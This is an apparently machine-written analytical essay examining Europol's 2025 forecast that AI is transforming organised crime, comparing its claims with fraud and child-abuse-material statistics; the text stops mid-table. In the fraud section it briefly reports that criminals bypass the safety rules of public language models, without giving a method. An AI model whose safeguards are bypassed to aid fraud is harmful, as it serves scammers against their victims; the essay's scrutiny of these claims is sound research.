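# Europol's 2025 forecast that AI would transform organised crime

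## What the report said about AI, on what evidence, and how it was received

Europol, the European Union's police agency, supports the forces of the 27 member states against serious cross-border crime and terrorism, mainly by pooling and analysing their intelligence. Every four years it publishes the EU Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment (EU-SOCTA), which Riehle (2025), in *EU-SOCTA 2025*, describes as its flagship report. The fourth edition appeared on 18 March 2025, after those of 2013, 2017 and 2021.

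The EU-SOCTA's main readers are the officials who decide what European police forces work on together. EU states coordinate this work through the European Multidisciplinary Platform Against Criminal Threats (EMPACT), which runs in four-year cycles. The report recommends priorities for each cycle, and the 2025 edition is for the 2026–2029 cycle.

Europol's *European Union Serious and Organised Crime Threat Assessment* (2025) argues that the "DNA" of organised crime is changing in three ways. Crime is destabilising society, partly through dirty money, corruption and violence, and partly because some criminal networks now work for hostile states. It is growing online, where some offences now take place from start to finish. AI and other new technologies are also accelerating it. Europol identifies seven key threats: cyber-attacks, online fraud, child sexual exploitation, migrant smuggling, drug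 trafficking, firearms trafficking and waste crime.

Europol meant the report to forecast organised crime as well as describe it. In its announcement, reproduced in CDE Almería's *The DNA of organised crime is changing*, Europol promised a report that "anticipates threats of tomorrow".

Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or code on request, and the large language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered video, image or recording that convincingly shows a person doing or saying something they did not. Agentic AI plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal with little human direction. In 2025 Europol used the phrase "fully autonomous AI" rather than the word "agentic", and did not define it, even though its boldest forecast depends on what the phrase means.

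### How firmly Europol made each claim

Europol made claims about AI throughout the report, in passages on subjects as different as ransomware and counterfeit pills. Its confidence in those claims varied widely, and readers have to judge it from the verbs. The table sorts the main claims. CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material, and phishing means messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money.

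| Strength | Claim | Europol's wording | Page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already happening | Generative AI has lowered the barriers to entry for digital crime | "have drastically reduced" | 21 |
| Already happening | Voice cloning and live video deepfakes open up new forms of fraud, extortion and identity theft | "amplifies the threat" | 21 |
| Already happening | AI tools have increased the amount of CSAM online | "has multiplied the volume" | 21 |
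| Already happening | Criminals use AI-generated content in phishing | "is also being used" | 41 |
| Already happening | Fraudsters use deepfakes to pose as chief executives | "are now being used" | 43 |
| Expected | Advances in AI will make cyber-attacks larger and more efficient | "will increase" | 41 |
| Expected | AI will make weapon designs easier to get and more precise | "will enhance" | 62 |
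| Expected | AI will speed up subsidy and benefit fraud | "will accelerate" | 74 |
| Expected | Online fraud, with AI's help, will outpace other organised crime | "is expected to outpace" | 89 |
| Merely possible | AI could automate ransom negotiations and sort stolen data | "can also be used" | 40 |
| Merely possible | Fully autonomous AI could lead to criminal networks run entirely by AI | "could pave the way" | 21 |

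Europol gave no probability or date for any of these claims. The report often uses the word "likely", but its annex on method doesn't define the word as a range of probabilities, and the closest it comes to a deadline is "the coming years". Because the assessment serves a four-year police cycle, it seems reasonable to use roughly the end of 2029 as the deadline for the expected developments, though Europol did not commit to one.

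The claims about the present are also vague. "Multiplied" could mean doubled or increased a hundredfold, and Europol gave neither a starting figure nor a later one.

The opening chapter also makes a stronger claim about AI in cybercrime than the specialist chapter on cyber-attacks supports. According to the opening chapter, cybercriminals already "leverage AI for attack automation", for manipulating victims and for getting past security measures. According to the specialist chapter, AI tools "will start playing an increasingly important role" as they improve. Its present-day examples are modest: AI-generated text in phishing, and faster development of new ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays).

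The report's detailed chapters describe AI changing crime that was already online, above all fraud and the production of abuse images, although Europol claimed that AI was speeding up organised crime as a whole. Firearms are a partial exception, though mostly a future one. The sections on migrant smuggling, drug trafficking and waste crime, three of the seven key threats, contain no specific claim about AI. They deal with social media, encrypted messages, booking apps and online adverts. In the conclusion, Europol wrote of the physical trafficking crimes that "relevant use cases of AI are on the horizon".

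The report mentions AI only briefly elsewhere. Europol listed AI-driven automation among the things that have "transformed illicit finance", and expected AI to help people who make counterfeit goods and fake medicines. It thought false customs documents might become easier to produce, and sanctions evaders might use AI tools more.

### The evidence behind the claims

Europol began with data it already held from investigations and from information that police forces had exchanged through it. It added answers to questionnaires about criminal networks and types of crime, which it had sent to member states and countries outside the EU. For the first time, it also invited private companies to contribute through its advisory groups. It supplemented this with research, official statistics and other open sources.

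Material of this kind works well for some questions. Europol used it to state that two-thirds of the criminal networks use violence or intimidation, and that altered-design notes make up about 30% of the counterfeit banknotes seized over four years. Europol gives no such figure for any claim about the overall effect of AI. One reason may be that police often cannot tell when AI was used. At the launch, Europol's executive director, Catherine De Bolle, said that officers may no longer know whether a human or an AI produced a piece of content, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence boosts potential of organised crime in EU tenfold*. She was talking about the difficulty of prosecuting people, but the same problem affects counting. An investigator who cannot see that AI wrote a scam message will not report it in the questionnaire, and one who merely suspects AI may report it wrongly,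 so the count could be too low or too high.

Europol's analysts use descriptive indicators to help describe a crime area and threat indicators to rank it. "Innovation and new technologies" is a descriptive indicator, so AI does not raise a crime area's rank by itself. But "future evolution" is a threat indicator, and a crime area's expected evolution is one of the three elements of the final ranking, along with the current threat and the impact. AI can therefore affect the ranking through the analysts' view of how a crime area will develop, and through the sophistication of the tools that networks use, which also counts towards the rank. Europol published no scores or weights, so outsiders cannot work out how much AI affected the ranking.

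The high rank of online fraud is weak evidence that AI is driving fraud, because the rank is based partly on a forecast that itself depends partly on expectations about AI. Using the rank to support that forecast counts the same judgement twice.

The published sources are thin. The document has 75 endnotes, and the first of them comes on page 25, in the passage on money laundering. The whole opening chapter, with its section on AI, has none. Across the rest of the document four endnotes attach to statements about AI, and they lead to only three documents:

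- Europol's own Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment of 2024 (the IOCTA, its regular report on cybercrime), for the use of deepfakes to impersonate chief executives.
- A July 2024 report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, for the likely pace of text-to-video technology.
- A Europol press release of February 2025, which two endnotes cite, about arrests over AI-made abuse images.

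Europol wrote two of the three itself. No endnote supports the statement that AI has multiplied the volume of CSAM, or any of the statements about AI in cyber-attacks, money laundering, weapons, counterfeiting, subsidy fraud or sanctions evasion. The cyber-attack chapter cites the EU's cybersecurity agency for a general rise in attacks, not for AI's role in them.

Only one of the report's 18 boxed case studies involves AI, that of a Danish suspect who sold access to AI-generated abuse images. The heading of the investment fraud section refers to a threat "driven by technology and AI", but the case beneath it is JuicyFields, a cannabis investment scheme that collapsed in July 2022. By Europol's account, AI played no part in that scheme.

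Europol may have evidence for claims that carry no endnote, since much of what it knows comes from live investigations and from police forces that would not want it published. Readers always have to take some of an intelligence-based assessment on trust. This applies to the claims about drugs and smuggling too, though there Europol could cite joint studies with the EU drugs agency and a longer record of seizures and arrests. The published evidence on AI is so limited that the claims about the present are best read as the considered opinion of people who see a great many cases. That opinion has some value, but it is not a measurement, and outsiders can check little of it.

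### Press coverage and the academic advisers

Most news reports led with AI. The Associated Press story *Europol warns AI is making organized crime ‘more precise and devastating’* (Corder, 2025) opened with AI "turbocharging" organised crime and paired this with state-sponsored destabilisation. Arab News' *AI ‘reshaping’ organized crime, warns Europol* (2025) used the same verb in its first sentence, followed by abuse images and money laundering. MCAC's *Europol warns of AI-driven crime threats* began with AI-powered scams. *Europol*, from the German technology site heise, instead presented encryption as the agency's target and noted that De Bolle was already asking for "regulated encryption" in 2021.

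The claims tended to become stronger as they were repeated. Agence Europe reported in a headline that AI was boosting the potential of organised crime "tenfold", but that number appears in neither the article nor the EU-SOCTA. The article is a translation from French, where *décupler* can mean either "multiply by ten" or "increase greatly", so a translation error is a plausible explanation.

The headline on Corder's story in the magazine *Fortune* was even less accurate. It blamed "highly realistic synthetic media" for spreading violence and normalising corruption, which Europol's text attributes to organised crime in general. The text discusses synthetic media in a separate passage about deceiving, impersonating and blackmailing people. The headline also applied De Bolle's phrase "more precise and devastating" to organised crime as a whole, although she was describing AI-driven attacks.

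Even Riehle's sober summary in a law journal overstated one of Europol's claims. Riehle wrote that all the physical crime areas are shifting and expanding under the influence of technology and AI, but Europol had written this only about the sources of illegal firearms.

At the launch, Maciej Duszczyk, a Polish interior ministry official, gave the example of a recent cyber-attack that he said was boosted by AI and had stopped a hospital's work for hours. Corder does not report how the Polish authorities knew that AI was involved.

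The closest thing to a scholarly review is a two-page reflection in the report itself by the seven members of Europol's Academic Advisory Group, including the criminologists Michael Levi and Letizia Paoli. They praised a "structured, data-driven analysis" and called the assessment a strategic asset. They especially appreciated the discussion of hybrid threats, meaning the mix of pressures that hostile states apply short of open war. They mention AI by name once, in a list of themes.

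They also asked for more peer-reviewed research, established theory and expertise from other disciplines, which would add to the work's "analytical depth and academic rigor", and for "clear and consistent definitions" in data collection to keep the results accurate. They welcomed Europol's decision to involve academics in revising the method for the next edition. The requests are politely worded, and they come from a group that had supplied research and advice on method for the edition under review, so I think they are more telling than the praise. Both apply especially to AI, because the endnotes on AI cite no peer-reviewed sources and the report doesn't define the central term of its boldest forecast.

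### From forecast to police powers

The assessment was meant to inform policy. In a foreword, Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner for internal affairs, wrote of the EMPACT process that "it all starts with the EU-SOCTA", and looked ahead to a new internal security strategy. *EU moves to turn Europol into an operational police force* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that this strategy, ProtectEU, promised Europol "an ambitious overhaul" that would make it "a truly operational police agency".

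The proposal followed in June 2026. The European Commission wants to double Europol's staff and set aside roughly €3 billion for the agency over the next budget period. According to Stanciuc, the proposal would also strengthen Europol's support for joint investigations, deepen its partnerships with private firms and countries outside the EU, and add what the Commission presents as stronger oversight.

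The argument since then has been mostly about data. Alexandersson (2026), in *EU vill ge Europol ännu mer makt över våra personuppgifter*, an article on a Swedish digital-rights site, sets out the main changes:

- Europol could process data about people before anyone has established that they have a link to crime.
- National police forces would send it more information automatically, and would share a cloud-based "Police Shared Data Space".
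- It could connect to Prüm II, the EU system for exchanging DNA profiles, fingerprints and facial images.
- It would have more room to run machine learning on large datasets and to work with technology companies.
- Some existing data-protection checks would change or become simpler, which the Commission describes as cutting administrative burdens.

Alexandersson sees the underlying change as a move from collecting data on people with a known link to crime towards searching large amounts of data to find such links. The Commission argues that cross-border investigations now need faster sharing and more advanced analysis. Critics reply that the powers are disproportionate and expose innocent people, and that automated decisions will be hard to scrutinise.

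In *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026), the civil-liberties group Statewatch similarly objects to "unprecedented access to personal data", including data for potential investigations, and describes the proposal as part of a wider plan to expand police use of AI. Computer Weekly's *EU proposes tech-backed expansion of Europol policing agency* (2026) also presents the data powers as the central issue in the dispute with human rights groups.

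Europol's record strengthens the objection. Clubic's *Bruxelles veut faire d'Europol une super police* (2026) reports that when the Commission presented its plan, Europol's own data-protection supervisor had already warned it several times about how it handles personal information. Laranjeira's *Bruxelas quer uma Europol armada com IA* (2026) reports that by October data-protection officials and members of the European Parliament were asking for oversight as strong as the new powers.

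All this gives weight to a common objection to threat assessments, that the agency describing the threat stands to gain staff, money and powers if people believe it. In their forewords to the March 2025 assessment, De Bolle wrote of taking Europol "a step further" and Brunner promised to strengthen the agency and improve police access to data. At the launch, Brunner spoke of funds to double Europol's staff, as Corder reported, and De Bolle renewed a call for new legal powers to obtain data, according to Agence Europe.

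One reply is that the ambition to enlarge Europol was older than the forecast, since De Bolle traced it to the Commission's political guidelines of July 2024. Another is that Europol did not have sole control of the text, since member states could review the draft and propose amendments.

The review's stated purpose was to make sure that Europol had interpreted each state's contributions accurately. This is a real check but a narrow one, because it doesn't test whether a prediction about AI is sound. Europol carried out the final quality assessment internally. The reviewing governments also had an interest in the report, judging by the foreword, in which the Polish interior minister asked for sufficient resources and a political debate on Europol's further development.

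The fraud and abuse that Europol described are real, and the agency's interest in the claim does not make it false. The objection applies most to the wording. A forecast without a number or a date can hardly turn out wrong, so an agency with something to gain risks little by choosing the stronger verb.

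## Whether AI has driven the growth of fraud and impersonation

Europol's claims about fraud are the easiest of its AI claims to compare with data. In its 2025 assessment, Europol called fraud the fastest-growing sector of organised crime and wrote that its scale, "driven by advancements in automation and AI", had already reached an unprecedented level. It expected fraud to keep growing and to outpace other organised crime. Payment and police statistics can show whether fraud is growing, but they are much less useful for finding the cause, because most count cases and money without recording how the fraudster worked.

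### What AI makes cheaper

In investment fraud, criminals persuade people to put money into a venture that is fake or can't pay. Attracting victims and keeping them talking, sometimes for months, is laborious. A deepfake of a celebrity can make an advert more convincing, and a language model lets a small team hold many conversations at once. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, describes scammers quickly generating thousands of conversations that look different to each victim.

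Business email compromise takes more preparation. Criminals break into an employee's mailbox, study the correspondence, and request a payment in the company's style, often with an invoice showing altered bank details. Language models make that style easier to imitate. Voice cloning and deepfakes can undermine the usual safeguard of calling the boss to check.

Romance fraudsters have long avoided phone and video calls because these would expose them, but AI can now fake a voice and face as well as write their messages. Europol also expected automatic translation to help them. This may matter more in the EU than in the United States, since a fraudster abroad once needed fluent Finnish or Hungarian to deceive people who spoke only that language.

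Large frauds don't need AI. JuicyFields, a cannabis scheme that Europol described without mentioning AI, sold stakes in plants for as little as €50. About 500,000 people signed up as "e-growers" and received their returns at first. The company had offices and staff, and appeared at cannabis events. In July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT, its operators deleted its social media profiles and locked investors out of their accounts. The reported damage was around €645 million. But one old case cannot show what has driven fraud since.

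### How fast fraud has grown

The broadest official series for Europe covers payment fraud and comes from the European Banking Authority (EBA) and the European Central Bank (ECB), which collect figures from payment providers across the European Economic Area. Banque de France's *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) gives the totals for 2023 and 2024, and The Paypers' *EBA and ECB report flags stable fraud rates but rising losses* adds those for 2022. The series ends in 2024, before Europol published its forecast.

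Figures for 2025 are available from the UK, which is outside the EU. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) covers fraud that British banks and card companies have confirmed. City of London Police's *UK victims lost £2.4 million every day to investment fraud in 2025* (2026) counts what victims report to the national fraud service.

| Series | What it counts | Before the forecast | 2025 | Is AI use recorded? |
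|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banque de France (EBA and ECB data) | Fraudulent payments in the European Economic Area | €3.4bn (2022), €3.5bn (2023), €4.2bn (2024) | Not covered | Not in the headline figures |
| UK Finance | Confirmed payment fraud with a loss | £1.21bn (2022), £1.17bn (2023), £1.23bn (2024) | £1.28bn | Not in the main tables |
| FBI | Reported losses to internet crime, mostly in the US | $10.3bn (2022), $12.5bn (2023), $16.6bn (2024) | $20.9bn | Yes, from 2025 |
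| City of London Police | Reports of investment fraud | About 26,500 (2024) | 34,673 | Only if the victim mentions it |

Every series is rising, so Europol was right about the direction, but the pace varies a good deal. British losses in 2025 were below the £1.31 billion of 2021, although the number of cases reached a record 4.1 million, most of them small card frauds. European losses rose by 20% in 2024, yet the EBA and ECB describe the fraud rate as stable at around 0.002% of the value of all payments. A 20% rise might not show in a rate rounded to one significant figure, so the stable rate is only weak evidence that fraud is not growing faster than payments.

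Generative AI spread widely after late 2022. If it were the main driver of fraud, growth should have picked up from 2023, but in the FBI figures it did not. Reported losses grew by about 57% a year between 2020 and 2022, from $4.2 billion to $10.3 billion, and by about 27% a year over the next three years. In dollars, the average annual increase rose slightly, from $3.1 billion to $3.5 billion. The comparison is rough, because the pandemic moved much of life online in the earlier years and high percentage growth is harder to sustain from a larger base. The European figures fit the AI explanation better, with growth of 3% in 2023 and 20% in 2024, but three annual totals are too few to be strong evidence.

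British figures by type of scam fit poorly with the claim about impersonation. UK Finance divides scams into two groups. In the first, the victim meant to pay someone genuine, but a criminal diverted the money. In the second, the victim paid the intended person, but that seller, adviser or lover was dishonest.

A cloned voice should help criminals most in diversion scams, which include chief-executive fraud, fake invoices and calls from a supposed bank or police officer. Losses to these scams fell by about an eighth in 2025. Chief-executive fraud cost £5.6 million, the least since 2021, and bank and police impersonation cost £55.5 million, the least since 2020. Losses to dishonest payees rose by 35% to £437 million, with records for investment, romance, purchase and advance-fee scams.

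Better defences may explain part of the fall. British banks now check whether the name on an account matches the intended payee, which stops many diverted payments but does little against a fake investment firm that the victim trusts. UK Finance counts only frauds that succeed, so attempts could be rising while losses fall. In a foreword to the same report, BioCatch, which sells fraud-detection software, reported 62% more scam attempts at nine British institutions in 2025. The 2025 figures for investment and romance scams also include some frauds that began well before that year, because victims may take years to realise what has happened.

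In the United States, by contrast, complaints to the FBI about people posing as government officials rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and the losses almost doubled to $798 million. But losses to business email compromise were only 3% higher in 2025 than in 2023, while investment fraud losses grew by 89% and romance fraud losses by 42%.

FStech's *Romance fraud victims lost over £102m last year* says that reports of romance fraud in Britain rose 29% in 2025. The police attribute the rise partly to greater awareness and confidence among victims. Investment and romance fraud are therefore growing on both sides of the Atlantic, as Europol expected, but the record on business email compromise is much weaker.

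### Whether fraud is outpacing other crime

Europol's 2026 IOCTA, *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime*, repeats that fraud is the fastest-growing area of organised crime, but its fraud chapter gives no growth rates for comparing fraud with other crimes. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* reports that INTERPOL's fraud-related notices and alerts rose by 54% from 2024 to 2025. The number of notices and alerts depends on how actively police forces pursue fraud as well as on how much fraud there is.

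Commercial estimates are mixed. Nasdaq Verafin, which sells anti-fraud services to banks, estimates in its *2026 Global Financial Crime Report* (2026) that worldwide fraud losses were $579.4 billion in 2025. Payments Dive reports that this was $53.3 billion, or about 10%, more than in 2023. Nasdaq Verafin also estimates that illicit finance of all kinds grew by about 42% over the same two years, so fraud grew more slowly than other illicit finance.

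The company is closer to Europol's view in its figures for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. *Europe's Financial Crime Inflection Point* (Harry, 2026) estimates that consumer scams in the region grew by more than 40% a year, compared with 21.4% for illicit flows overall. The region is far larger than the EU. The estimates lend some support to the claim about scams, but not to a claim about all fraud.

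*Europol Says Fraud Schemes are Now the Fastest-Growing Area*, an article about the IOCTA in the trade publication Security Management, puts EU fraud losses at $64.1 billion in 2025 but names no source. The figure does not appear in the IOCTA's introduction or fraud chapter. It may come from Nasdaq Verafin, which publishes regional estimates, but the regional figure in Harry's article is $132.9 billion and covers countries across three continents. The $64.1 billion figure is not evidence of growth until someone identifies its source and what it counts.

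Other totals for Europe differ by a factor of ten or more. DW reports a survey by the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a nonprofit, that put scam losses in 15 European countries at about €50 billion in 12 months, roughly 12 times the EBA and ECB's total for 2024. Only 39% of respondents who had interacted with a scam reported it, but under-reporting at that rate would explain only a factor of two or three. The rest of the gap presumably comes from different definitions and from scaling up a sample of 22,200 people, a few of whom lost very large sums. Investigate Europe's *Europe is facing a growing scam crisis* (2025) gives €4 billion a year for online investment fraud alone. These estimates can't be combined to show a trend.

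### How often AI appears in crime reports

The FBI began tagging AI-related complaints in its 2025 figures. Readers can use these figures to calculate AI's recorded share of each kind of fraud, but not yet how that share is changing.

| Crime | Complaints tagged as AI-related | Share | Losses tagged as AI-related | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 22,364 of 1,008,597 | 2.2% | $893m of $20.9bn | 4.3% |
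| Investment fraud | 4,356 of 72,984 | 6.0% | $632m of $8.65bn | 7.3% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 626 of 23,159 | 2.7% | $19m of $929m | 2.0% |
| Business email compromise | 135 of 24,768 | 0.5% | $30m of $3.05bn | 1.0% |
| Government impersonation | 260 of 32,424 | 0.8% | $7m of $798m | 0.9% |

Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion between 2024 and 2025. Even if all the losses tagged as involving AI were new in 2025 and would not have happened without AI, they would account for only about a fifth of the rise.

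The true share could be much higher. A victim may notice a strange-looking video but has no way of knowing that a language model wrote an email. Business email compromise depends heavily on text, so its 0.5% is probably the least reliable figure in the table. For AI to have played a part in half of all losses, more than nine-tenths of the AI-related losses would have to be untagged, which is possible with written messages.

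The tag can also overcount. It applies whenever the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", so a complaint about a fake AI trading program would qualify even if the scammer used no AI. Investment fraud, where such sales pitches are an obvious lure, accounts for 71% of the tagged losses. About 8,900 of the tagged complaints are also missing from the FBI's breakdown by crime type, and the FBI does not explain why.

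The FBI leans towards thinking the share is too low. It compares the $632 million of AI-related investment losses with total investment losses of more than $8 billion and concludes that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. But the same gap would also appear if most of those scams did not use AI, so it can't settle the question.

In Britain, the City of London Police received 956 reports in which victims identified AI as a factor in 2025–26, up from 193 the year before, and the reported losses rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. For comparison, victims reported losing £879.8 million to investment fraud alone in 2025. The fivefold increase in reports, from a low base, could reflect more AI fraud, more public awareness of deepfakes, or both. The police also replaced their national reporting service in December 2025, which may have affected what people were asked or chose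 to mention.

The individual cases behind these numbers are mostly victims' accounts. One person told British police they had invested in a scheme after seeing a celebrity recommend it in a social media video. A trading platform then displayed false profits and encouraged further payments. The victim later found warnings that the endorsement was probably AI-generated. Other victims believed that criminals had cloned their voices to get through telephone banking security. The police summary gives no sums for these cases and reports no arrests.

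American victims reported losing more than $5 million to "distress" calls, in which the caller poses as a relative in trouble, sometimes with a cloned voice. The FBI also describes job applicants whose lips don't match their voices in online interviews, and who usually want access to a company's network. These accounts are strong evidence that criminals use AI, as Europol said, but they don't show how much money criminals make from it.

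Even a perfect count of frauds that used AI would not measure AI's effect on the growth of fraud. A fraudster who writes emails with a chatbot might have written them by hand a few years earlier and stolen just as much. Showing that AI drove the increase would require knowing how many frauds would have failed, or never started, without it.

### What else is driving fraud

Europol's 2026 IOCTA contains much evidence for causes other than AI. Its one fraud case study is about telephone hardware. A SIM box holds hundreds of SIM cards, which let criminals send texts and make calls cheaply, hide where they are, and open accounts on services that require a phone number. Seven Latvians ran at least 1,200 of these boxes with 40,000 SIM cards and rented them to other criminals, who created more than 49 million online accounts. Police from four countries arrested the group in October 2025, and Europol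 put the damage to victims in the millions of euros.

Advertising may matter more for the frauds that are growing fastest. According to Europol, investment fraud involving cryptocurrency now happens largely on very large online platforms, where criminals can buy adverts aimed at likely victims. UK Finance says that 66% of scams in which the victim authorises the payment begin online. Banks have a motive to stress this, since they must reimburse many victims and want technology companies to share the cost. But the US Federal Trade Commission also found large losses, with $2.1 billion reported lost in 2025 to scams that began on social media, according to Security Management.

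Two other methods in the IOCTA are mainly technical. In one form of relay attack, a hidden device in a cash machine or payment terminal reads a victim's card and a camera captures the PIN. The device passes the card data in real time to an accomplice, who withdraws money at another machine. Europol reports that such attacks increased in the EU during 2025. Cryptocurrency drainers are malicious programs that empty a digital wallet after its owner is tricked into approving a transaction. Their developers rent them out. Thefts by drainer rose and fell with the cryptocurrency market during the year.

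Cryptocurrency investment scams, the most lucrative fraud in the American figures, also rely heavily on human labour. They cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, and the FBI says that criminal organisations in Southeast Asia run most of them, using trafficked people who are forced to do the work. AI may make these workers more productive, but the organisations still need them.

Europol's evidence on AI in the same chapter is more specific than in 2025, but still includes no numbers. Fraudsters use generative AI to write scripts for call-centre staff, to help with coding, and to pose more convincingly as bank helpdesks or police officers. They often use public language models whose safety rules they have learned to bypass. The most telling example is the voice bot, which calls large numbers of people and passes the promising ones to a human fraudster. Such bots can directly increase the volume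 of fraud, because screening calls used to take up staff time. Europol doesn't say how many fraud centres use them or how many victims they find. It describes agentic AI in fraud as still developing.

These causes overlap. A deepfake endorsement reaches victims through a paid advert, and a chatbot can send its messages from accounts that a SIM farm created. Many of the frauds that use AI would be much smaller without this older infrastructure, and AI makes some of it more profitable. The evidence supports a more modest claim than Europol's: AI is helping a growing number of fraudsters, above all in investment fraud, but nobody has shown that it is the main reason fraud is growing.

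## Whether AI has multiplied child sexual abuse material

We can estimate how much AI has added to the total amount of CSAM because trained analysts examine the files and some organisations publish how many they judge to be AI-made. Fraud statistics, by comparison, rarely record whether a criminal used AI.

In its 2025 assessment, Europol wrote that AI tools had already multiplied the volume of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) online. It also expected AI to speed up production further, and warned that synthetic material makes victims and offenders harder to identify. Taken literally, the claim about volume covers all CSAM, so it would be true only if AI had at least doubled the total. AI-made material could grow a hundredfold from almost nothing and still fall far short of doubling the total.

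### Why synthetic images are a burden for investigators

Europol's 2026 IOCTA divides AI-made child sexual abuse material into fully synthetic images, which depict a child who doesn't exist, and partially synthetic images, which are existing pictures altered with AI.

A fully synthetic image can lead investigators to search for a victim who doesn't exist. Hotlines give priority to pictures they haven't seen before, because the child may still be in danger. The *2025 CyberTipline Report* from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) explains that NCMEC uses software to recognise files its staff have already labelled, so that they can concentrate on new ones. A newly generated image matches no labelled file, so it takes up time that staff could spend on pictures of real and possibly continuing abuse.

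An altered image involves a real child, but it can mislead police about what happened to that child and when. If the original was an ordinary photograph, the child may never have been physically abused. Or the image may appear to show a new crime against a child whom police rescued years ago. In either case, investigators have to identify the child before they know whether there is an emergency.

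### The Danish platform

Both Europol assessments illustrate the problem with the same case. A 28-year-old Danish man produced AI-generated CSAM and distributed it through an online platform, which he advertised on social media. Members paid online for a password and also gained access to a community of about 1,500 people, who traded advice on using the technology and avoiding detection.

Danish police arrested him in 2024. With Europol's support, they then led an investigation across 19 countries into customers in 29 countries. It identified 273 suspects and led to 25 arrests, which Europol dates to February 2025.

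It is doubtful whether this was organised crime in Europol's own sense. The 2025 assessment calls serious and organised crime "a profit-driven activity" at its core, but describes the payment on this platform as "symbolic". It also says sexual interest in children motivates most people who produce, distribute or view CSAM. The exceptions are financial extortion and professional production for sale, where offenders often have no such interest. In 2026 Europol called the same platform a "subscription business" with "paying customers". Neither account gives a price or total takings, so readers can't tell which description is more accurate.

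The newer wording fits the IOCTA's wider argument that offenders are increasingly selling CSAM rather than exchanging it within trusted circles. Europol adds that many of the new sales sites are scams that take payment and deliver nothing. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) also found subscription services for AI-generated material, which it describes as early signs of commercialisation (IWF, 2026). The Danish case is good evidence that one person can now make such material and supply it internationally, but weak evidence that AI is strengthening criminal networks.

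It was also a small operation by the standards of this crime. Kidflix, a streaming platform that police shut down in 2025, had more than 1.8 million registered users and about 80,000 videos. Europol does not link Kidflix to AI.

The IOCTA repeats the 2025 claim about volume almost word for word. Its section on synthetic CSAM has a heading about rising production but contains no count of images, videos or reports.

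### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

The IWF's analysts assess material that the public, companies and police send them, and also search for it themselves. They record an AI image as criminal CSAM if it is realistic enough to pass for a photograph, and count cartoons and similar pictures separately.

The charity publishes its results in several units. Each report it counts is one in which analysts found abuse material, and a single report may cover many files. The image and video counts cover individual items. The table combines figures from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* and the summary of its annual report. The 2024 figures for still images and for all items come from subtracting the 2025 numbers from a two-year total.

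| Unit | AI-generated, 2024 | AI-generated, 2025 | Change | AI share of all CSAM recorded in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 193 | 491 | +154% | 0.2% of 311,610 |
| Still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | −34% | 1.0% of 449,298 |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | 265-fold | 5.4% of 63,682 |
| Images and videos together | 7,007 | 8,029 | +15% | 1.6% of 512,980 |

The same charity's data for the same year can therefore support a headline about a 265-fold increase, a modest increase or a fall. The Japan Times reported yet another figure, a 400% rise in the first half of 2025, when the IWF found AI material on 210 web pages, up from 42 a year earlier.

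The IWF's analysts link the growth in video to the release of better video models in 2025. They suspect that some offenders switched from still images to video, which would explain why the number of still images fell. The AI videos are also more extreme, with 65% in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of videos of real children.

Still images have since increased again. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that the IWF confirmed 6,310 in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in the whole of 2025. The charity's annual report gives a 2025 figure of 4,586, which would make the increase 38%. News reports compared the new figure only with 2025, an unusually low year for still images. The half-year figure is about 10% below the total for the whole of 2024. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be about 1.8 times that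 of 2024. The new figures leave out videos, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026).

Europol's expectation of faster production therefore looks sound, but its claim about total volume does not. Even if none of the AI items in the IWF's 2025 data replaced other material, AI increased the total by less than 2%, and the number of videos by about 6%. The share was smaller still in 2024, the last full year before Europol made the claim, when only 193 confirmed reports involved AI, out of about 291,000 (a total inferred from the IWF's 7% growth in confirmed reports in 2025).

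The IWF warns that its counts don't measure how common the material is worldwide, and that the AI total depends partly on where its analysts look. Its analysts will miss much of what offenders share in encrypted groups, where Europol has found bots that produce synthetic CSAM. They may also mistake some AI images for photographs. But AI could account for half of the items recorded in 2025 only if analysts had made that mistake with almost half of everything they classed as real, which seems unlikely.

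AI's share of newly made material could be much higher than its share of the total, because old images circulate for years. NCMEC has received images of one child's abuse more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Fewer than half of the 29.4 million images that companies sent it in 2025 were unique. None of the figures above separates new material from old, so they can't show how much AI has changed what offenders now produce.

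### How people misread the American figures

NCMEC's numbers are far larger and at first seem to support Europol. US companies must report suspected CSAM on their services to NCMEC's CyberTipline. Because those companies have users worldwide, 77% of the reports in 2025 concerned uploads from outside the United States. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025, a 22-fold rise between 2024 and 2025.

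But AI-related reports do not always involve AI-generated images. Amazon's AI division sent more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after checking the data it uses to train its models. Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data* quotes the company as saying it scans this data, some of it from the public web, for known CSAM. Amazon also said it was not aware of its models ever generating any. Its reports therefore concerned abuse images that already existed, and contained nothing police could act on.

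One company's screening can greatly change the national total of reports. In 2024 Amazon and all its subsidiaries made 64,195 reports of every kind, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Fallon McNulty, who runs the CyberTipline, called the new volume "really an outlier".

NCMEC has since published a breakdown of the 2025 reports. Most of its figures are minimums, so they add up to slightly less than 1.5 million.

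| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
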